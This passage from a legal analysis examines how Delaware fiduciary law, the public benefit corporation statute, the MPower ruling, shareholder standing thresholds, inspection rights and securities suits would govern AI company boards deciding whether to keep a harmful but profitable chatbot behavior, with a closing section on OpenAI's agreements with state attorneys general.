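Suppose the directors reject the correction in order to keep the $300 million a year, and a shareholder later brings an oversight claim over the company's settlements with harmed users. The shareholder would probably lose. The staff's findings reached the board, so a reporting system evidently existed. The findings were a clear warning of harm, but if no law forbids the flattery, they were not a warning that the company was breaking the law. In 2015 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of General Motors because the board had a system for reporting risk, even though the company's conduct had led to the deaths of customers.

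SB 53 would probably not help this shareholder, since it deals with catastrophic risks and the chatbot harms people one at a time. A more specific law might, and ZwillGen notes that some states are focusing on companion chatbots and mental health treatment. If such a law covered the chatbot's conversations with people in crisis, the same staff report would show the directors that the company was breaking the law, and they could not simply ignore the report.

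The directors may be more exposed to liability for the year before anyone established the problem. The case would look a lot like Blue Bell if the chatbot was the company's only product, the board had no committee for user safety and never scheduled a discussion of it, and hundreds of complaints reached managers but not the board. The shareholder would still have to persuade a judge that user safety was a central compliance issue for a product without the detailed federal rules that govern food.

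A different kind of danger would put the board in a much worse position. Suppose a model that earns $300 million a year turns out to be very good at helping people build biological weapons, and the company has committed in its SB 53 framework to withdraw any model that crosses a stated danger threshold. The staff tell the directors that this model has crossed it. If the directors keep selling the model anyway, they are very likely breaking the law knowingly and for profit, and a shareholder would have a strong claim. But the company wrote the framework itself, and a board that wanted more discretion could have approved a vaguer one.

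## The public benefit corporation statute and its first court test

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is still a Delaware corporation, and its directors owe the usual duties of care, loyalty and oversight. If a PBC knowingly broke its own SB 53 framework, its board would be in as much trouble as any other company's. A PBC differs in what its directors are supposed to run the company for. The rules are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, which Delaware passed in 2013. No court ruled directly on the duties of PBC directors until July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026).

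### What the statute requires

Section 362 describes a PBC as "intended to produce a public benefit" and to operate responsibly and sustainably. The charter can name one or more benefits, and almost any benefit qualifies. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of a negative one, on any category of people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. The statute's examples include religious, artistic and technological effects.

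A lot therefore depends on how the founders word the benefit. Anthropic's charter, which Lévesque quotes, commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A director who wants to withdraw a dangerous model can point to the word "responsibly", while one who wants to keep selling it can point to "develop" and argue that the revenue pays for the research.

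Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation's conduct", and the benefit named in the charter. It does not rank or weight these interests, so two boards could consider the same harm and the same revenue, reach opposite decisions, and both comply.

The people materially affected can include people who are not customers. A PBC's directors have to consider the victims of a scam message that a model helped to write, even if the victims' losses will never cost the company anything. This is probably the statute's largest change for AI companies, because much of the harm a model can do falls on people who never used it.

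Section 365(b) provides a safe harbor for decisions that call for balancing. It treats directors as having satisfied their fiduciary duties if their decision is "informed and disinterested" and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this as a business judgment rule written into the statute. The subsection also denies the public any claim of its own against the directors.

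Section 365(c) helps directors who fall outside the safe harbor. An exculpation clause does not cover bad faith or disloyalty, so a shareholder who wants damages will try to describe a failure to balance as one of those. Under Section 365(c), unless the directors have a conflict of interest, a failure to balance is neither bad faith nor disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation or of the company's power to cover its directors' legal costs. A company can choose the stricter rule in its charter. Under the original 2013 law, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, directors had this protection only if the charter gave it to them. The legislature made the protection the default in 2020.

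Under the same subsection, a director's shares do not by themselves create a conflict of interest over a balancing decision, unless they would create one in an ordinary corporation.

A PBC must also send its shareholders a report at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must include goals, facts and an assessment. But the board chooses the goals and the measures, and the company does not have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

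### MPower's rescue

MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC, lends money to international students to study in the United States, and by 2025 it had lent more than $600 million. Its lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash on January 31, 2025, and it was about to fall short. In October 2024 it had hired an investment bank to sell up to $100 million of new stock at more than $20 a share, but the effort failed.

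Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, held about $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5 percent of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of the directors. On January 20 the funds offered MPower $15 million. On January 30, a day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million but asked for the option to swap the $109 million of debt for stock at $2.04 a share, a price they later raised to $2.25. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. The swap would give the funds nearly 85 percent of the company and cut the other shareholders' portion from 74.5 percent to about 15.

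The board approved the terms the next day but kept the right to look for a better deal. Tilden Park's two directors did not vote. In February the board referred the matter to a special committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian Capital, and told Gordian to find the same amount of money with much less dilution. Other investors could review the company's information and make offers from March 6 to March 15. The shareholders who later sued complained that Gordian never approached obvious candidates such as Sallie Mae and SoFi, and that it rebuffed a group of existing shareholders who offered to raise $20 million themselves.

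MPower's chief executive and one of its lawyers recommended a shareholder vote, and a member of the special committee had said much the same in January. In mid-March, the owners of more than half the stock wrote to the board to object to the deal and request a vote. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without a shareholder vote. The funds agreed to lend $28.1 million and gained the right to appoint a total of seven directors and to veto new stock, new debt, mergers, and the hiring or firing of managers.

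Shareholders with nearly 30 percent of the stock sued in August 2025. They accused the committee members of breaching their fiduciary duties and the two funds of helping them. Their complaint was entirely about money, and they did not allege that MPower had neglected its students.

### Why the best-price duty did not apply

Both sides accepted that the Revlon rule would apply if an ordinary corporation handed over control in this way, but they disagreed about what the rule means for a PBC. Cook found that Delaware's rulings are unclear about what kind of rule Revlon is. In some, courts treat it as a standard of conduct, meaning that directors have a duty to get the best price. In others, courts treat it as a standard of review, meaning that directors have no special duty in a sale, but judges look harder at how they carried out their usual duties.

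The judge held that Revlon cannot bind the directors of a PBC as a standard of conduct. The statute requires them to balance the sale price against the public benefit and the interests of the people affected, so they cannot make price their only objective. Even the plaintiffs admitted that the rule would need some modification. Strine had predicted this result in a 2014 article, which listed the end of Revlon for these companies among the statute's most important consequences.

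If the AI company with two bidders were a PBC, its board could accept $50 a share from the bidder who promised to keep the safety restrictions, and say publicly that the restrictions were the reason. It could also take the rival's $51 if it weighed the interests and decided that the money mattered more. The ruling doesn't indicate how large a discount a board may accept, so a board that turned down $80 for $50 couldn't be sure that a court would uphold its decision.

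Part of Revlon may survive as a standard of review. Cook saw no reason to think that a public benefit in the charter removes the directors' temptations that lead judges to apply enhanced scrutiny to sales of control. He suggested that a court might ask whether the directors' balancing "fell outside the range of reasonableness", and he called this "PBC" enhanced scrutiny. He also cited a 2014 article by Frederick Alexander and others, who imagined that a judge might check whether directors had obtained the most total value from a sale but let them decide how to divide it between shareholders and the public.

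He did not decide whether any such test applies. If one does, it will matter mainly when an AI company is up for sale, and a vote on whether to retrain a chatbot would not trigger it.

### Why the shareholders lost

Cook decided the case under the safe harbor. He put the burden on the shareholders to allege facts suggesting that the committee had failed to meet one of the safe harbor's conditions. The shareholders had already conceded that the three directors were disinterested.

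That left two conditions. The statute does not define "informed", and Cook left open how strictly a court should apply that requirement when control of the company changes hands. Under the business judgment rule, the shareholders needed to allege gross negligence, which their lawyer had told the court they could not do. Under enhanced scrutiny, they needed to show that the committee's efforts to inform itself were unreasonable. Cook reasoned that because PBC directors must weigh three interests, a complaint has to address whether they informed themselves about all three, but this one discussed only the search for better financing.

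Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) reads that passage as requiring a plaintiff to show an unreasonable failure on all three interests. Taken literally, this would have the odd result that a board that studied the revenue closely and never looked at the harm to users would count as informed, because it had studied one of the three interests. The shareholders before Cook had ignored the other two interests entirely, so a later court could easily read the passage less strictly.

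The remaining condition is that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved the decision. Cook treated this as the old test for waste. MPower had received money it urgently needed, and the shareholders did not argue the point.

In a later brief, the plaintiffs tried a different argument, that the committee had not balanced anything. Cook rejected it because it was not in their complaint and they had no facts to support it. He pointed out that they could have inspected the company's records under Section 220 of the Delaware Code before suing, but had chosen not to. He dismissed the case with prejudice, which means they cannot bring the same claims again.

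The claim against the two funds also failed. If directors qualify for the safe harbor, the law treats them as having done their duty, so no one else can have assisted a breach. An exculpation clause leaves the breach in place, so a lender or buyer who helped with it may still have to pay.

The decision is important, but it should not be relied on too heavily. Gibson Dunn warns that the complaint Cook ruled on made unusually generous concessions, and the Delaware Supreme Court may still disagree with him. PBC status also may not have changed the result. Cook wrote that he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim against the directors anyway, because of MPower's exculpation clause and because of Section 144, which Delaware amended in 2025 to shield certain deals that disinterested directors approve in good faith. Ordinary corporations can use both protections. Greco and Guarnera note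 that Section 144 may now protect an ordinary board that sells control, which narrows the practical difference between ordinary corporations and PBCs.

It is also a strange first case for a law about public benefits. The directors used the statute to defeat shareholders who wanted a better price, and they won without having to show how much, if at all, they had considered what the deal would mean for students.

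### The flattering chatbot in a PBC

Suppose the company with the flattering chatbot is a PBC, and its charter names its public benefit as "artificial intelligence that helps people think clearly". The directors read the revenue estimate and the evidence of harm. They approve the correction and, like the ordinary board, candidly record in their minutes only the moral reason for it and no business reason.

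Those minutes would invite a lawsuit in an ordinary corporation, but they are close to ideal in a PBC. The users are people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a chatbot that tells them their delusions are insights fails the stated benefit fairly directly. A shareholder who sued would have to allege that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that the correction was waste, and only the waste argument would be available here. Cook measured waste by what the company received and did not have to decide whether progress toward a public benefit counts as receiving something. It would be surprising if it did not, since the company exists partly to produce that benefit.

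Now suppose the directors read the same documents and vote the other way. They discuss the users in crisis, ask whether a warning message would help, and conclude that $300 million a year will pay for research that does more good than the flattery does harm. The same safe harbor protects them, because the decision is informed and disinterested, and keeping $300 million a year is not waste. A judge who thinks the directors got the balance badly wrong has no authority to substitute a different one.

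Cook's reading of the sound-judgment condition as a test for waste makes this protection even broader. As worded, the condition could deny protection to a board that kept a feature worth $10,000 a year after learning that it drove several users to suicide. Most people would say that no one of sound judgment could approve that. But the decision would pass the test for waste, because the company received $10,000 and gave up nothing. The only issue in the MPower case was what the company had received for its stock, so a court that faced facts like these might well return to the statute's wording.

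A board would be in a weaker position if the staff had sent it the evidence of harm and it read only the revenue estimate before deciding. A shareholder could plausibly argue that the directors were not informed. But the shareholder would probably collect no damages if the charter had an exculpation clause, because Section 365(c) would stop the failure to balance from counting as bad faith. A court could still order the directors to make the decision again properly, though they could read the evidence and reach the same answer.

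### Permission or requirement?

PBC status permits safety corrections but generally doesn't require them. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance competing interests, but it rarely dictates the outcome. Lévesque, who compares AI companies with different legal structures, goes further and argues that all of them "ultimately move to the beat of the market". That is a claim about how companies behave, which the statute can't settle.

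Lawyers who advise these boards would say this understates the duty. Wachtell Lipton (2026) writes that PBC directors "can and must" weigh the other interests, and that choosing the form is "not a free pass". Simmerman and colleagues make the related point that directors' duties have a different purpose in a PBC.

Their strongest argument is that directors of a PBC may openly pursue goals other than profit. When a director of an ordinary corporation wants to protect strangers from a model, a colleague can object that the board is not allowed to give the money away. In a PBC that objection is wrong. This could matter a good deal even if nobody sues, since directors tend to follow their lawyers' advice about their duties.

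The other half of the case concerns records. Wachtell Lipton want a clear record that the board considered each interest, and Greco and Guarnera would put it in the minutes and the board's papers. Gibson Dunn add that the quality of the discussion will matter more than a formal mention of each interest. A board that follows this advice has to ask its staff for the evidence of harm. If it then rejects the correction, shareholders may later be able to inspect a record showing that it knew about the people in crisis and preferred the revenue. Some directors would approve the correction to avoid leaving such a record.

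The argument about aims is convincing. The argument about records is weaker, because the pressure comes more from lawyers' advice than from the law. As Gibson Dunn acknowledges, Cook did not hold that minutes must address each interest separately, and MPower's committee won even though the shareholders found no record of any balancing. A competent lawyer can also write a paragraph that mentions all three interests when nobody has considered them.

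The report that a PBC must give its shareholders every two years has a similar weakness. The chatbot company's board could choose to measure its public benefit by the share of conversations that users rate as helpful, and the flattery would raise that number.

PBC status therefore removes a real legal worry for directors who already want to fix a model, but it does much less to pressure directors who don't.

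### How a company adopts the status and drops it

A corporation keeps PBC status only as long as its shareholders and directors want it to. Delaware originally made the status very hard to acquire. Under the 2013 act, an ordinary corporation that had already sold stock needed approval from 90 percent of every class of its shares, including nonvoting shares, so the holders of one small class could block the change. Shareholders who had not voted for the change could demand an appraisal, in which the Court of Chancery sets a fair value for their stock. A PBC needed approval from two-thirds of each class to become an ordinary corporation again.

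In 2015 the legislature lowered the requirement to two-thirds of the voting stock, so that the same threshold applied to adopting the status and dropping it. That rule still appears in the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019). In 2020 the legislature removed the special vote and the special appraisal right. The remaining part of Section 363 bars a nonprofit without stock from merging with a PBC. A company now changes its status the way it changes most of its charter, with a board resolution and a majority of the outstanding voting stock, unless the charter requires more. In a company with 300 million voting shares of a single class, the number needed to adopt the status fell from 270 million to 200 million in 2015, and to just over 150 million in 2020. The number needed to drop it fell from 200 million to just over 150 million in 2020.

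The easier rules have probably encouraged more companies to try the form, but they make it a weaker promise. Suppose the chatbot company's directors approve the correction and a majority of the shareholders are furious about the $300 million. The shareholders cannot win in court, but they can elect new directors at the next annual meeting. The new board can propose deleting the public benefit from the charter, and the same majority can approve it. The company is then an ordinary corporation, and its directors again need a business reason to protect anyone.

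A company can give up the status quietly, as Elon Musk's xAI did, though under Nevada law. A state record, SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), shows that xAI was formed on March 9, 2023. It organized as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the form, with the stated aim of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. The Decoder also reported that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of that impact and a published report.

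MediaPost dates the end of xAI's benefit corporation status to May 2024, about fourteen months after the company was formed. *From Algorithms to Altruism*, an article by the law firm Farrell Fritz about a later funding round that valued xAI at $50 billion, still described the company as a leading example of a benefit corporation. It suggested that eager investors might have overlooked the structure, which xAI had already given up. xAI has since merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and in July 2026 it took the name SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

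Shareholders of a Delaware PBC would be harder to surprise. The company must mention its status in every notice of a shareholder meeting, and shareholders would normally have to vote before it could drop the public benefit from its charter. Users, and employees who own no stock, would have no vote.

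## Who may sue: the ownership threshold in Section 367

Users also have no right to sue a PBC's directors for neglecting its mission. Under the opening clause of Section 365(b) of the Delaware Code, PBC status does not give a director "any duty to any person" based on that person's interest in the public benefit or the effect of the company's conduct on them.

The directors must therefore weigh the interests of people to whom, under the clause, PBC status creates no duty. If the flattering chatbot persuades a user to stop taking his medication, he can't sue the directors even if they never considered people like him. He can still sue the company over his own injury, because the clause removes only the duties that would come from PBC status. He would have to prove that the chatbot hurt him, and if he won, he would probably get compensation rather than an order to retrain the model.

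This rule is sensible. Anthropic's stated beneficiary is humanity, so without the rule more than 8 billion people might have a claim each time the company released or withheld a model. But the PBC subchapter does not assign enforcement to a regulator or an attorney general instead. Outsiders can look for other legal grounds, as Elon Musk did when he sued over OpenAI's charitable purpose, but under the PBC statute itself only some shareholders can enforce the balancing duty.

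### Two percent or $2 million

Under Section 367, plaintiffs suing to enforce the balancing duty must own, individually or together, at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company's shares trade on a national stock exchange, the plaintiffs need 2 percent or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. The $2 million threshold therefore applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

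Until 2020, the section was worded as a permission. The old text, preserved in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), provided that shareholders above the same threshold "may maintain a derivative lawsuit" to enforce the balancing duty. Someone with a single share could have argued that the threshold applied only to suits on the company's behalf, and that she was suing on her own behalf. The present text rules out that argument by barring "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" to enforce the duty unless the plaintiffs meet the threshold. It also clarifies that plaintiffs who meet the threshold must still satisfy the other conditions for a derivative suit.

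The threshold applies only to suits about balancing. A shareholder with one share can still bring a derivative suit alleging that the directors had a conflict of interest, or that they ignored reports of a model breaking the law. Plaintiffs below the threshold so have a reason to present a complaint about balancing as another kind of claim, and it is unclear how far a court would allow this.

Two percent of one of the largest AI companies is a very large sum. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic 2026). Two percent of that valuation was $19.3 billion, so an investor would have had to provide nearly 30 percent of the money raised to qualify through that round alone. An employee with $10 million of stock would have needed more than 1,900 colleagues with the same amount to reach the threshold together.

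Six months later Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each. They closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, November 19, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A plaintiff now needed only $2 million of stock, or 20,583 shares at that day's closing price. The offering put 1.127 billion shares on the market, enough for more than 46,000 stakes of $2 million at the offering price.

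OpenAI was still private when Anthropic listed. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-investment valuation of $730 billion. That implies a value of $840 billion after the investment, or slightly more, since OpenAI expected other investors to join.

| Company and date | Value | 2 percent | Stock needed to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 (private) | $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
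| Anthropic, November 19, 2026 (listed) | $1.75 trillion | $35 billion | $2 million |
| OpenAI, February 2026 (private) | $840 billion | $16.8 billion | $16.8 billion |

### Who owns more than 2 percent

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, easily meets the threshold. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the foundation owns 26 percent of the company and Microsoft 27 percent. *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) valued the foundation's stock at about $140 billion at the end of 2025. The rest was rights to shares, which would not count toward the threshold until the foundation converted them into stock. But the foundation appoints OpenAI's board, so it has little need to sue the directors.

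Three of the investors OpenAI announced in February probably meet the threshold as well. Amazon's $50 billion would buy about 6 percent of a company valued at $840 billion, and the $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank would buy about 3.6 percent, assuming they invest the full amounts on those terms.

Amazon was due to hold 14.7 percent of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.7 percent, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon's shares carry no votes, but Section 367 counts outstanding shares and makes no exception for nonvoting ones. Amazon could also raise its stake to 23.8 percent by converting notes it holds into stock. Even very large investments can fall short of 2 percent. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's nonvoting stock at the time of the offering, less than 1 percent of the company.

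Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, these are mostly technology companies with business reasons to invest. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes such stakes as big technology companies' hedges on their own AI work. Amazon and Microsoft also sell computing power, and Nvidia sells the chips. It is hard to imagine any of them suing an AI company for profiting too much from a harmful model.

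Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists partly to protect the company's mission, seems unable to sue under Section 367. The Associated Press reports that the trust votes through a single share, which has no economic rights and which the trustees cannot sell. One share among billions is far below 2 percent, and a share that cannot be sold has no obvious market value. The trust's power comes from electing directors, so it would have to pursue a dispute over the mission through the board.

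### An investor who cares about the mission

Suppose the company with the flattering chatbot is a PBC listed on Nasdaq. An investor who cares about its mission buys $2 million of its stock, planning to sue if the board neglects its users. Her stake meets the ownership threshold, but she still faces several other obstacles to suing.

First, a derivative plaintiff must have owned stock at the time of the conduct she is suing over. If the board rejected the correction in February and she bought her shares in March after reading about it, she cannot sue over the rejection. Likewise, people who first bought stock in Anthropic's public offering can challenge what the board does after they become shareholders, but not earlier decisions, such as one made in the summer of 2026.

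She also needs to own $2 million of stock on the day she files the suit, which may be a problem if the scandal has lowered the share price. If her stake was worth $2 million and the price has dropped by 10 percent, it is now worth $1.8 million, and she has to buy another $200,000 of stock or find another shareholder to join her. Starting with a larger stake would be safer.

A shareholder who wants to sue also needs evidence. Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets shareholders inspect certain company records, with no minimum stake, and the MPower plaintiffs' failure to use it counted against them. According to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025), the courts had gradually extended the section from formal documents, such as board minutes, to emails and text messages, some of them many years old. The Delaware General Assembly narrowed the section in March 2025.

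A shareholder can now normally see only the kinds of records that the statute lists, including board minutes, materials that directors received, three years of annual financial statements, and questionnaires about directors' independence. To get emails or texts, she must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary, according to Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025). (Zeberkiewicz helped draft the amendments.) The company can also black out anything that does not relate to her purpose. The new rules apply to every request made after February 17, 2025 (Mayer Brown, 2025).

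A shareholder's request to inspect company records must have a proper purpose, which JD Supra's *Amendment of Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporate Law* describes as one "reasonably related to the stockholder's interests". A shareholder who asked an ordinary corporation for records about harm to its users would probably have to explain how that harm threatened her investment. Showing a proper purpose should be easier in a PBC, because only shareholders can enforce the duty to consider those users.

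The larger difficulty is that much of the best evidence at an AI company is likely to be in engineers' messages and test results. If the chatbot company's managers condensed a year of research into a two-page summary for the board, she would probably get the summary and the minutes but not the research. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) points out that the companies best placed to benefit from the amendments are those that keep thorough and consistent board records. Good minutes may therefore help her by showing what the directors knew, but they also make it harder for her to get other records.

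### Demand, damages and what a court could order

The investor must then ask the board to sue, unless she can argue convincingly, as the pension funds did in the 737 MAX case, that most of the directors could be personally liable.

That argument is unusually weak here. If the charter has an exculpation clause, Section 365(c) makes it very unlikely that a director without a conflict of interest will pay damages for bad balancing. The law therefore treats such directors as able to consider her request impartially. If they refuse it, the business judgment rule normally protects the refusal, and the case could end without any judge considering the chatbot.

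She could try to avoid this by suing on her own behalf, since Section 367 mentions individual actions. But she would have to show that she suffered an injury separate from any harm to the company. That injury would be hard to identify if the flattery raised the value of her shares.

Even if the court hears the case, the plaintiff still has to overcome the safe harbor. She will probably fail if the minutes show that the directors read the evidence of harm before they chose the more profitable option.

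Even if she wins, the court is unlikely to award damages, partly because of exculpation. Damages in a derivative suit also only compensate the company for its losses, and the flattery brings in $300 million a year. Unless it eventually costs the company more than that in lawsuits or lost customers, the company has no loss to recover. A board that neglects its mission for profit will often leave the company richer, so a suit for damages is a poor way to enforce a mission.

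The remaining remedy is a court order. A judge could declare that the directors breached the balancing duty, or tell them to reconsider with the evidence in front of them. A judge is much less likely to order the company to retrain the chatbot, because the statute leaves the balancing to the board. Reconsideration may still help the investor if publicity makes the directors embarrassed to repeat their original decision. But to get it, the investor would have to keep $2 million in the company's stock and possibly spend years in court.

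An investor who wants more profit faces the same obstacles. Suppose the directors approve the correction, and a hedge fund with $2 million of stock sues, claiming that they gave too little weight to shareholders' financial interests. This suit would also enforce the balancing duty, so the threshold applies, along with the rules on timing, records, demand and the safe harbor. The fund's one advantage is that it can point to a measurable loss of $300 million a year. But Section 365(c) and an exculpation clause would probably prevent the company from recovering any of that loss from the directors.

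The MPower plaintiffs were investors of this kind, and they lost despite holding nearly 30 percent of the company. The same obstacles protect directors whether they neglect the mission or give up revenue for it.

### The report to shareholders

Section 366 entitles PBC shareholders to receive the statement about the public benefit and the people affected at least every two years, without having to ask for it. The board sets the goals and the measures, so it can meet this requirement without telling shareholders much about the decisions that matter most. It does not have to disclose when it chose revenue over the public benefit, the results of safety tests or disagreements among directors. No outsider has to check the statement unless the charter or bylaws require it.

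Suppose the chatbot company's board rejects the correction shortly after sending out one of these statements. The next may not be due for almost two years. If the board has chosen education as its objective, it could accurately report in that statement that 400,000 teachers use the chatbot and never mention the users in crisis. The board would have omitted people whose interests the statement was supposed to cover, but a shareholder who received only the statement might not know.

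Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley often sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. She thinks someone surrounded by that belief might not ask the right questions about public benefit or know how to measure it. A board in that position could sincerely write a very favorable assessment of its own company, so dishonesty may not be the main problem.

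The ownership threshold probably does not apply to a shareholder who sues only to get the statement. Section 367 covers suits to enforce the balancing duty in Section 365(a), and the reporting duty is in a different section. If a PBC failed to send the statement, someone with a single share could reasonably ask a court to order the company to send it.

### Suits over false statements

Federal securities law also bars companies from misleading investors about important facts when they sell stock, and it lets investors sue if they lose money because of a false statement. Section 367 does not apply to these suits because they do not enforce the balancing duty, so even someone with ten shares can bring one. The investor often sues on behalf of everyone who bought the stock while the statement was affecting its price.

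Suppose the chatbot company tells investors that it promptly corrects any model it finds to be harming users, when its board has read the evidence about the flattery and voted to keep it. A newspaper publishes the staff's findings, and the share price falls from $100 to $80. An investor who bought 500 shares at $100 has lost $10,000 and has a promising claim, though she will usually have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. She may not have to show this if the statement was in the document the company filed for its public offering.

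In this suit, the company can be held liable for lying about the flattery but not for keeping it. The investors would have had no claim if the company had told them, "We may keep profitable features that harm some of our users." Any damages go to the investors, while the harmed users get nothing and the chatbot may go on flattering people. The company can also avoid the next suit by changing what it says without changing the model.

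Broad promises give investors little basis for a lawsuit. In its filings Anthropic wrote that "we strive to help bring humanity safely into an era" of powerful AI, and it would be hard to prove that a company was not striving to do this. A filing can also warn investors about what might go wrong. Anthropic's contained more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. An investor who later claimed that Anthropic had not disclosed the dangers of advanced AI would be unlikely to succeed.

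Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, is more hopeful about disclosure. He told the Associated Press that going public will bring out much more information about Anthropic, partly because securities law requires it and partly because the company will want investors' trust. He thinks this incentive could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's corporate structure.

He may be right about specific, checkable claims, such as whether a company ran a particular safety test before a launch. A company that makes such a claim has a strong reason to keep it true. But the threat of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to make fewer such claims, and a vague safety policy is less useful to everyone, including the staff who have to follow it.

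### Nuisance suits and trillion-dollar companies

The main argument for a threshold is that it prevents nuisance suits. Almost any decision about a model's behavior involves some balance between money, users and the public. Without a minimum stake, anyone could buy one share of Anthropic for about $100 and sue over its next release because the model refused too many requests or too few. Even a hopeless suit costs money to answer, and a company may pay to settle one just to be rid of it. Founders who expected many such suits might decide not to form a PBC. A minimum stake also makes it more likely that the plaintiffs care what happens to the company after the case.

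These are good reasons to have some threshold, but they do not justify one that grows with the value of a private company. In a private PBC worth $10 million, a shareholder needs $200,000 of stock to sue. At Anthropic in May 2026, a shareholder needed $19.3 billion, or 96,500 times as much. The threat from nuisance suits was not greater by the same proportion, while the harm Anthropic could do by neglecting its mission was presumably much greater than a small startup's. A threshold that high blocks serious complaints as well as frivolous ones, and most of the investors who can meet it have a commercial interest in the company's growth.

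The other obstacles also stop many of the weak suits that the ownership threshold stops. A judge can dismiss a complaint because the plaintiff bought stock too late, failed to ask the board to sue or didn't show why the safe harbor doesn't apply. Getting a case dismissed still costs the company money, but much less than a trial.

In a large listed company, the threshold has the opposite weakness, because it does little to limit who can sue. Two million dollars is less than a millionth of Apple's value and slightly more than a millionth of Anthropic's. An advocacy group could reach the threshold by finding 200 supporters who each own $10,000 of stock. The main protections for Anthropic's directors are the safe harbor and the limits on damages.

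The legislature could extend the $2 million option to private companies. It would need a way to value stock that does not trade on an exchange, and the price in the latest funding round would be a reasonable start. For now, OpenAI's shareholders must own about $17 billion of stock to bring this kind of suit. If the company lists its shares, the threshold will fall to $2 million.

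## OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

Most public benefit corporations answer only to their shareholders, because the PBC statute assigns no regulator to enforce the mission. OpenAI is different because it is controlled by a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise nonprofits. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets or do business in the state.

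In October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for a long list of promises. One promise bars OpenAI's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security issues, which goes well beyond the PBC statute.

### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it launched a commercial subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary's management and had a right to all profits above a set of caps, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). (Not For Private Gain is a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring.)

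In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. A PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have no more control over the company than any other minority shareholder. A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) complained of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. But under pressure from Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, OpenAI had already agreed that the nonprofit would keep control.

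The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, and removed the profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that will give it more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A spokesperson for Jennings said that states do not often intervene in this way and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*.

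### What OpenAI promised

California's terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's are in a separate Statement of No Objection that largely matches it. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions. These are the most important apart from the rule about shareholders' money:

- The Foundation holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell the company or to give other stock a vote on directors.
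- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can demand changes or halt a release, even if the model's risks fall below OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings.
- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The PBC must give the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge.
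- Senior PBC executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The Foundation must give the office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a material cut in its own special rights.
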